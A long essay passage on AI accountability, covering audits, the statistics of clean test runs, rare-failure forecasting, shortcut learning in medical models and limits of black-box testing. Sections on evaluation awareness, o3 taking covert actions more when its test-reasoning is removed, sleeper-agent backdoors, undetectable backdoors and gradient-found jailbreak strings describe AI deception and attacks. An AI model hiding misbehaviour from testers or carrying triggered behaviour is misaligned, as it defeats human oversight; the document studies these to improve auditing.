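Most disputes are about simpler facts that ordinary records can settle. A log of the inputs might show that the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment. A version record shows which model scored the applicant and when it was last updated. If the bank also records how often its employees depart from the score, a court can judge whether they were really deciding anything. A regulator needs outcome statistics, such as default rates among accepted applicants in different groups, to see whether the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

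The company has to keep these records at the time, because a later order to retain them cannot recover a log that nobody saved. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems within very large online platforms.

### The nH Predict case

A dispute over care for older Americans is a good test of how much records can settle. UnitedHealth Group, which owns a large US health insurer, also owns naviHealth, the company behind a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with past patients and estimates how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care the patient will need. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and their families allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off care their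 doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims based on the insurance contract to continue and dismissed others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The insurer's records could show which account of the tool's role is right. For each patient, they should contain the date nH Predict gave for the end of care and the date coverage ended. If reviewers judged patients individually, the gap between those dates should vary with the clinical notes. If coverage nearly always ended around the predicted date, the estimate may in practice have determined when it ended. A very accurate tool would also produce small gaps, so the most informative cases are those where the treating doctor wanted care to continue past the predicted date.

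Instructions to staff also matter for accountability. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Inspecting the model could not have revealed that target.

The lawsuit's best-known number covers only denials that patients appealed, so it does not establish the tool's error rate. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal a denial, and those who do win more than 90% of the time. The plaintiffs present the 90% figure as the tool's error rate. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, and patients would win 180 of them. No one would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and almost 100%. The appeals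 cannot narrow this range much because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A panel of independent doctors could narrow it by reviewing a random sample of a few hundred denials that nobody appealed.

Without opening the model, the insurer could have told each patient the predicted number of days, the personal data behind the prediction, the coverage rule that the reviewer thought they no longer met, and how to appeal. A family could then have pointed out, for example, that the husband listed as a carer at home had died.

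The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency responsible for this insurance, told insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care. To enforce that, the agency would need to see the gaps between predicted and actual end dates, denial rates before and after the tool was introduced, and the doctors' review of unappealed cases. A court could also order the company to produce staff targets, training material and version records, under seal if necessary. Each insurer's annual rates of denial, appeal and reversal would be enough for the public to compare companies.

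None of this would give a competitor the formula. If these figures showed, for example, that the model's estimates were consistently too short for people living alone, and the company or regulator needed to find out why, they would have a reason to look inside the model.

### Audits and their consequences

The United States has no federal law comparable to Articles 74 and 92. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory can change its mind. Illinois does have an audit law, SB 315, and a state can use a law to compel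 a company that would rather keep auditors out.

Even when the law requires an audit, how useful the audit is depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine, and whether the company can edit the report. OpenAI could edit the report when outsiders investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

A more basic objection is that an audit produces information, but accountability also requires someone to act on it. In Bovens's terms, an auditor can obtain an explanation and pass judgement, but usually cannot impose consequences. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. A missing report does not prove a violation, because the law gives employers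 wide discretion over whether it covers their tools. The law also does not forbid employers from continuing to use a tool after an audit finds bias.

Defenders of audits can rightly reply that no regulator could act fairly without evidence. That is a reason to decide before an audit starts who will receive the findings, what they must do about a bad one, and by when. CK's case shows the risk of leaving this open. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining its assessment, and that decision became final. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it but declined to, saying the company had already said enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision. More than five years after she won, the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

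## What testing from outside can establish

A regulator can count how often an AI system makes errors, and for whom, without seeing its weights. One failure in such a test proves that the system can fail. A long run of correct answers is weaker evidence, because it only puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, and that limit depends on how many cases the tester tried.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

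Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and a tester draws n of those cases independently. The chance of passing one case is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To get a limit with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

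(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
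| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A developer who reports 3,000 clean tests has shown something useful, but a system that fails about once in 1,000 uses would still pass all 3,000 one time in twenty. The tests can't establish whether the true failure rate is that high or far lower.

A single failure in 3,000 tests loosens the limit to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need roughly 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000. A developer who repairs the fault can't keep adding to the earlier test count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run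 without failures. The same applies to any update that changes the model's behaviour.

The result of a failure-free test is easier to use when stated as the chance that the program will keep running without failure than as a confidence level. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will survive another 1,000 hours, and only a 10% chance that it will survive another 9,000.

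### What the limit takes for granted

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. A hospital can come close to meeting the assumption by testing a sepsis alarm on its own recent patients, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has to guess what people will ask.

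The cases also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each of them 100 times, and the system treats all the rewordings alike, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 30. The limit is then about 1 in 10. Reusing a test set is also a problem, because a developer who adjusts the system until it passes those cases learns little about how it handles others. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

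Someone has to score every answer correctly. If a grader notices only half the failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate. Correct scoring matters more as tests become easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 follow-up to their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the software that runs the tests and the method that judges the results. For example, a credit-scoring system can process a million invented applications in minutes, but nobody knows which of the invented applicants would have repaid.

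Finally, the system must behave during the test as it does in use, which fails if a model recognises that someone is testing it.

### Where the cost becomes prohibitive

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability a tester wants to demonstrate, and for the most dangerous uses it soon exceeds what anyone could run. Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, from just one of the many critical systems on board.

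In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a claim that software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the test would take 114 years. Even these figures assume that the tester stops at the first failure, which gives only a very rough estimate of the failure probability.

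Removing faults found during testing improves reliability less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system and estimated after each repair how long the system would run before failing again. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the faults that often cause failures early on, so the faults that remain are mostly rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

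Butler and Finelli note that testing takes far less time when a system receives few inputs and a tester can run each one very quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days could be enough for the same target. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Many AI systems that make one decision about one person are closer to this case than to flight controls, and their testers lack cases with known outcomes rather than time.

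The best-known modern example is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND that applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. In practice autonomous cars will sometimes kill people, and measuring their actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

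A large commercial fleet can collect miles much faster than 100 test cars, but the public is then taking part in the test. Littlewood and Strigini say a regulator can therefore refuse the system, allow it with limited confidence, or accept a less demanding target early in the system's life and defend that choice as a political judgement about risk.

They argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what other evidence exists. Later writers often credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they rejected in 2011. Other evidence can raise confidence, but it must itself be justified. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe the conclusion before the test begins.

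### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testing language models poses a milder version of the same problem. A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then use it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at the larger scale from tests in which none had occurred (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

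Researchers have proposed recording how close each request came to causing a failure. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a request that it refuses almost every time may still draw out a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. A pass-or-fail test treats a near miss the same as a request that would never succeed.

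They then look at the most dangerous requests in the sample. In an invented example, the worst request in a typical hundred succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the worst in a thousand succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros halves, from eight to four, when the sample grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. Jones and colleagues fit such a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample and extend it. The mathematics of extreme values, which describes how maximums grow in large samples, gives some reason to expect this shape but doesn't guarantee it.

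They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of sample size and model, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they can make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

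An estimate within a factor of ten is useful when there is no other, but it is a poor basis for certifying that something will not happen, and over a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than that. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, at least 100 full answers to each request were sampled and checked for the key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

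The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test sample, well short of the billions of requests in real use. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. People who want to misuse a model change their requests when the first attempts fail, and the study did not cover that. The cheaper version of the method needs the model's output probabilities, which is grey-box access. With only black-box access, an outside tester has to pay for hundreds of answers to each request.

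One of their results applies even when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, about ten harmful answers will appear, even though anyone who checked a few requests would have judged them all safe.

### The Epic sepsis model

Common failures are much easier to find. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, sold hospitals a sepsis alarm with an undisclosed formula, and hundreds of them used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the alarm's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays.

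The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the alarm would have gone off in 18% of stays, missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and been right about once in eight alerts. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated in time. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the alarm before they use it. Tuning the threshold would have reduced either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but it could not have raised the 0.63, which does not depend on a threshold.

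The researchers found this without opening the model. They needed its scores, the patients' records and a defensible definition of sepsis. They could also have used fewer patients, since 300 sepsis cases would have been enough to estimate that the alarm caught about a third of cases, give or take five percentage points. Any hospital that used the alarm could have made the same comparison.

In October 2022 STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to adapt the model to their own patients before using it. A second Michigan study of the original model, published by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model did little better than chance on those scores, which suggests that the alarm had partly been picking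 up the doctors' own suspicions. This finding also came from comparing scores with records, but with closer attention to timing. The Michigan figures do not apply to the revised model, so a hospital that installs it has to repeat the comparison.

### When outside testing is enough

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access to the finished model. Training data and design documents can raise suspicions, but the same data and the same design can produce models that behave differently, so only tests of the model itself show what that model does. They list four further merits:

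- It exposes little of the company's code, data or trade secrets.
- Auditors can test a system before release, and on situations that have not yet arisen.
- The same audit works on different systems and still works after a redesign, as long as the form of the inputs and outputs stays the same.
- Software is easier to question repeatedly than a company's recruiters, who could also pretend to be fairer than they are.

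Cen and Alur slightly overstate the last point when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That holds only if the company gives the auditor the version and settings that its customers use.

An audit also needs a rule for what to conclude when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a regulator tolerates one failure in 1,000 and an auditor has run 100 tests without a failure. The system may comply, or it may fail 30 times as often as allowed. If the law presumes compliance, the system passes, and the company gains by handing over as little data as it can. If the law presumes noncompliance, the company has to supply about 3,000 tests without a failure. New York City's hiring law calls for "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who starts by presuming a tool is fair can never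 confirm its fairness with statistical significance, however much data is available.

The costs above, and Shen's point that testing works best on data from real use, give a short list of conditions under which a buyer or regulator can rely on tests alone:

- The question is how often the system fails, or for whom, and nobody needs to know why.
- Recent cases from the place of use are available, with outcomes that someone can check.
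- The tolerable failure rate is no lower than about 3 divided by the number of independent cases the tester can afford.
- The tested version is the one in use, and the tests start again when it changes.
- Nothing suggests that the system, or the company behind it, treats test cases differently from real ones.

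## Where testing from outside fails

A test's assumptions can be false without any sign of it in the results. A medical model may score well because something irrelevant in the test images correlates with the diagnosis, and software may detect that it is being tested and behave better only during the test.

### X-ray models that read the markings

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported AI models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. To see what such models had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, with X-rays from two sources. One US hospital supplied 112,120 images of patients without COVID-19, and an online collection, mostly figures from scientific papers, supplied 408 images of patients with it. A network could therefore use any consistent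 difference between the two collections, however trivial, to identify the patients with COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset with X-rays only from the region around Valencia in Spain. They used the same measure as the Michigan sepsis study, on which guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on either dataset scored 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on X-rays from the other.

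To find out why, the researchers used gradients to highlight the pixels that most influenced each output. These pixels were often outside the lungs, in arrows, at the edges of the image, or in the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. In the example they show, the raw score for the X-ray of the patient without COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the estimated chance of disease from about one in a million to about one in two. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four raised the score by more.

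Only the highlighting needed white-box access. Anyone able to submit images could have swapped the letters, and the test on another dataset had already shown that the networks were unreliable. A hospital could therefore have avoided these networks by testing them on outside data, without looking inside them. The highlighting helped explain the failure by suggesting what to swap.

But outside data does not expose every shortcut. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both datasets. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at every hospital, a network can raise its score at any of them by relying on the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

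In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a model can gain from knowing where an X-ray was taken. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule based only on which hospital an X-ray came from scored 0.861 on the combined test data. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

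Their pneumonia network, trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, scored 0.931 on the combined test data from both hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images. So anyone who had the test results and the hospital names could have spotted the inflated score by scoring each hospital separately. Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was in the training data. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the combined data. With a tenfold difference, its score rose on the combined data but not in Indiana.

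Many medical models lose much less accuracy when they move to a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six, including a commercial system for prostate cancer that fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on outside data and a chest scan model that fell from 0.91 to 0.90. A small drop is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Covering parts of the image doesn't always reveal a shortcut either. In the experiments in *Mask of Truth*, this gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, but the scores of a glaucoma model showed no sign of any. The paper also warns that a network can focus on the right part of an image and still use the wrong feature there. An inspector therefore has to ask how the patients with and without the disease came to be in the data, and what else differs between them.

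### A true pattern that would have harmed patients

The pneumonia network described earlier rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Data from other hospitals would not have reliably fixed this, because the pattern probably held wherever hospitals gave those patients extra care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers never used that network on patients. On one dataset it scored 0.86, well above the 0.77 of logistic regression, a simpler method with weights that people can read. They learned of the asthma problem from a third model, less accurate than the network, which had stated the pattern as a written rule. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example,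 the network might have recommended treating them at home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but was easy to correct.

Their caution seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the patients. In this model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In the conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the old network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed these patterns because the rule-based model had no rules about them. The readable model scored 0.857 on this dataset, slightly better than every other method compared, so being readable did not make it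 less accurate.

Even so, a tester could probably have found these patterns from outside without suspecting asthma first. The data contained only 46 facts about each patient, few enough to change each one in turn and have a doctor review the results. Changing two facts at a time would involve only 1,035 pairs. X-rays are much harder to test this way. At the resolution Zech and colleagues used, an image has 50,176 pixels, and changing one of them means nothing to a doctor. The tester first needs an idea of what to change, such as the letters at the edge.

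Only someone who knew how the hospitals treated patients with asthma could explain why those patients died less often, because the reason can't be found in the weights or the tests. An inspector of a medical model should therefore always ask what care the patients in the data received.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. Laboratories run these tests with the car's wheels on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software monitored signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, it ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it ran them less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

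The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have produced the same numbers. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, without reading any software. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The road tests could not establish that the difference was deliberate. Volkswagen admitted this only after regulators had questioned it for more than a year and threatened not to approve its next models.

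The case suggests that inspectors of AI systems should compare results under test with results in ordinary use, and ask what a system could use to tell the two apart. They should also find out whether the developer knew the test cases in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who does can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Language models that recognise tests

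A language model can recognise a test without anyone having built that ability on purpose, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write a test detector. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes this evaluation awareness in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) as a by-product of a model's growing general ability to reason about its circumstances.

It is hard to tell whether a model intends to mislead a tester, but the tester does not have to settle that. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) defines deception as outputs that lead someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system, whatever the system intends. The paper lists gaps in supervision and changes in the system's circumstances among the conditions that can trigger deception, and the move from testing to real use can involve both.

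Apollo Research collects measurements from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. During evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all produced text speculating that they were being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made such statements at a rate of 0.8%, but Anthropic found unstated signs of awareness in the model's activations at a rate of 6.5%. In separate work, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, which showed signs of awareness 16% of the time even though the model never mentioned a test.

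There is no ground truth for unstated awareness, and both methods can be wrong, so neither 6.5% nor 16% is a settled rate. But if these rates are even roughly right, a tester who looks only for open statements of awareness will miss most cases.

Even a low recognition rate can matter, depending on which tests the model recognises as tests. Suppose a developer has run 3,000 tests without a failure, and the model recognised 195 of them (6.5%). If those 195 were much like the rest, the developer could leave them out, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 940. But the most dangerous requests may also look the most like tests. The 195 could then include nearly all the dangerous requests, and the developer would learn little from the other 2,805 about how the model responds to them.

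### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, so how often it recognises tests doesn't by itself show that the results are wrong. Comparing runs where the model does and doesn't mention a test isn't enough either, because the two groups may contain different tasks.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

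The objection is partly right, because the model still took covert actions in almost a fifth of the runs where its reasoning said it was in a test. But the change was large enough to matter to a tester. In the runs where o3 had mentioned a test, the measured rate was 13.2%, and it nearly doubled without those passages.

These figures cover one kind of misbehaviour in one model, which newer ones have since replaced. The true effect could be larger, since deleting a sentence about a test doesn't necessarily remove the recognition from the model's activations. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of this recognition in two of its own models, some kinds of misbehaviour also increased. In principle, recognising a test could instead make a model behave worse. A model that treats a scenario as fiction might do things that it would not do with real users, and the test would then exaggerate the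 danger.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume a model's recognition of a test always affects the results of black-box tests, and that they should be given access to the model's activations. It carries out such evaluations for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its evidence does support the claim that outsiders need more than black-box access to measure the effect, because black-box access doesn't let them edit a model's reasoning. Black-box tests are still useful, since a covert action in a test proves that the model can take one. Testers can also make their cases more realistic by replaying real requests, with the users' permission, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the cars on the road.

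### Behaviour behind a rare trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have seen only secure code.

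A secret phrase is harder to guess than a date. If a trigger consists of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10,000 trillion possible phrases, and a tester checking a million a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. The sampling bound from the previous section is still correct, but it covers only inputs that resemble the tester's, and someone who knows the phrase can use it at any time.

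Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no cleverer method of searching can be relied on to solve this problem. They consider a customer, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a model that sorts applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by altering it slightly. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, they established two results:

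- For any such model, someone can make a backdoored version that no efficient black-box test can tell from the original. Even a tester who can query both versions cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ.
- For certain kinds of network, a backdoor can also escape white-box inspection. An inspector with all the weights and the training data still has no efficient way to tell whether the network contains one.

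"Efficient" here means that the search finishes in a feasible amount of time. The second result gives a reason not to treat white-box access as a guarantee, but the proof covers only some simple kinds of network, not the language models in use today. Both results concern backdoors that a skilled person hides on purpose. They don't imply that accidental faults from training are equally well hidden, and inspectors have often found such faults.

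A buyer who worries about deliberate backdoors should therefore ask who trained the model and who could have altered it since. The safest remedy is to have someone trustworthy retrain it from checked data, which is expensive for a large model. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to disable some backdoors without finding them, by averaging the model's outputs over copies of each input with small random changes. This works only when the backdoor depends on small changes to the input.

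### Filters that hide the model

In 2015 Google Photos, which sorts people's pictures by what they show, labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google then blocked the label. When Tom Simonite tested the service for Wired in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), it recognised many kinds of animal, but searches for gorillas found nothing. A tester counting wrong uses of the label would have recorded no errors, but couldn't have told from that whether the model behind the block still confused people with gorillas.

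The filters around a chatbot can also hide how the model behaves. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 dangerous requests. The model might refuse the other 99 itself, or it might produce harmful answers to 20 of the 100, with a filter blocking 19. Both versions get the same test result, but the second version's rate of harmful answers rises to 20 in 100 if a user finds a wording that the filter misses or a business customer gets access without the filter.

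An inspector can find out whether the model or a filter stopped each request by asking the developer to run the same requests with the filters off, or to supply a log showing which component stopped them. Neither method requires anyone to look at the weights. The inspector also needs to know which customers can use the model without the filters.

### How far better outside testing can go

Casper and colleagues argue that even when outside tests find failures, they reveal little about the causes. Testers can look for a cause by varying the inputs and seeing how the output changes, but such methods can fail to identify the input that mattered. A dishonest owner can also build a system so that these methods give innocent explanations for harmful decisions. A hiring system, for instance, may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

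A fault is harder to repair when its cause is unknown. A developer with a list of failures can mainly train the model on them, which may fix the listed cases without removing the fault, and may introduce new faults. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost completely undid the safety measures in language models. A tester who can only send requests cannot fine-tune the model, so they would not find an ability that returns this way.

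The argument for testing only from outside is that people can test much better than they usually do. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's point is fair for source code, which seldom settles a dispute, but it does not cover access to weights or activations.

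Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods of finding harmful answers are competitive with white-box ones, particularly for language models. Testers can generate huge numbers of requests and keep the ones that work, improve requests step by step, or train another model to write them. Requests written by people are also among the most effective. White-box access helps less with text than with images because gradients show how to make small changes to an input, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

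Outsiders can also use attacks developed with white-box methods. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues reply that someone with direct white-box access will find different failures as well. Gradient searches can produce strings of apparent gibberish that make a model misbehave and that people would be unlikely to try. Three contributors to their early 2024 review worked at Apollo Research, so the two sources' calls for deeper access are not fully independent.

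Better outside testing would have caught several of the faults in this section. Hospitals could have tested the X-ray models at other sites, and researchers could have changed each of the 46 facts about the pneumonia patients. But sending more requests cannot distinguish a model's behavior from its filter's, and testers cannot expect it to reveal a backdoor protected by a secret key. In those cases, even a tester with a larger budget would need the developer's cooperation.

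## Deciding whether to open a system, and how far

Looking inside a model requires its owner's cooperation and usually weeks of skilled work. For a bank or hospital that has not yet chosen a system, it is easier to use a model that people can read.

### Whether a simpler model would do

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this option in her 2019 article on high-stakes decisions. One of her examples is COMPAS, the US reoffending tool, whose formula is secret and which can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. She compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. A user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits:

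- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin argues that this is common when the data form a table whose columns mean something, such as age, debts or prior offences. Many models then predict about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a readable one. She also doubts that explanations can make up for a model's opacity. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

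COMPAS is easy to match, however. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that it was right about 65% of the time and that a formula using only age and prior convictions did as well. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model is better evidence for Rudin's argument, because it performed about as well as much stronger competitors. A readable model can also be unfair. The first rule above predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, but a judge can see that and reject it.

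Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require sellers to report how well readable methods did on the same task. A bank can run this comparison itself if it has enough data. Suppose its opaque model misjudges 8% of past borrowers, a readable points table misjudges 8.5%, and the two disagree on 5%. With n borrowers, the margin of error on the half-point gap is about 1.96 × √(0.05/n). The bank needs roughly 7,700 borrowers before that margin is as small as the gap. With only 2,000, it has no good evidence that the opaque model is better.

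Nobody has a readable substitute for a language model, such as a list of rules that can summarise a contract or write working code, and Rudin's argument about meaningful columns doesn't extend to free text. But a firm can often replace the language model with something readable in the part of a job where mistakes matter most. A lender could use a language model to copy figures from payslips into a form, have an employee check them, and use a points table to make the decision.

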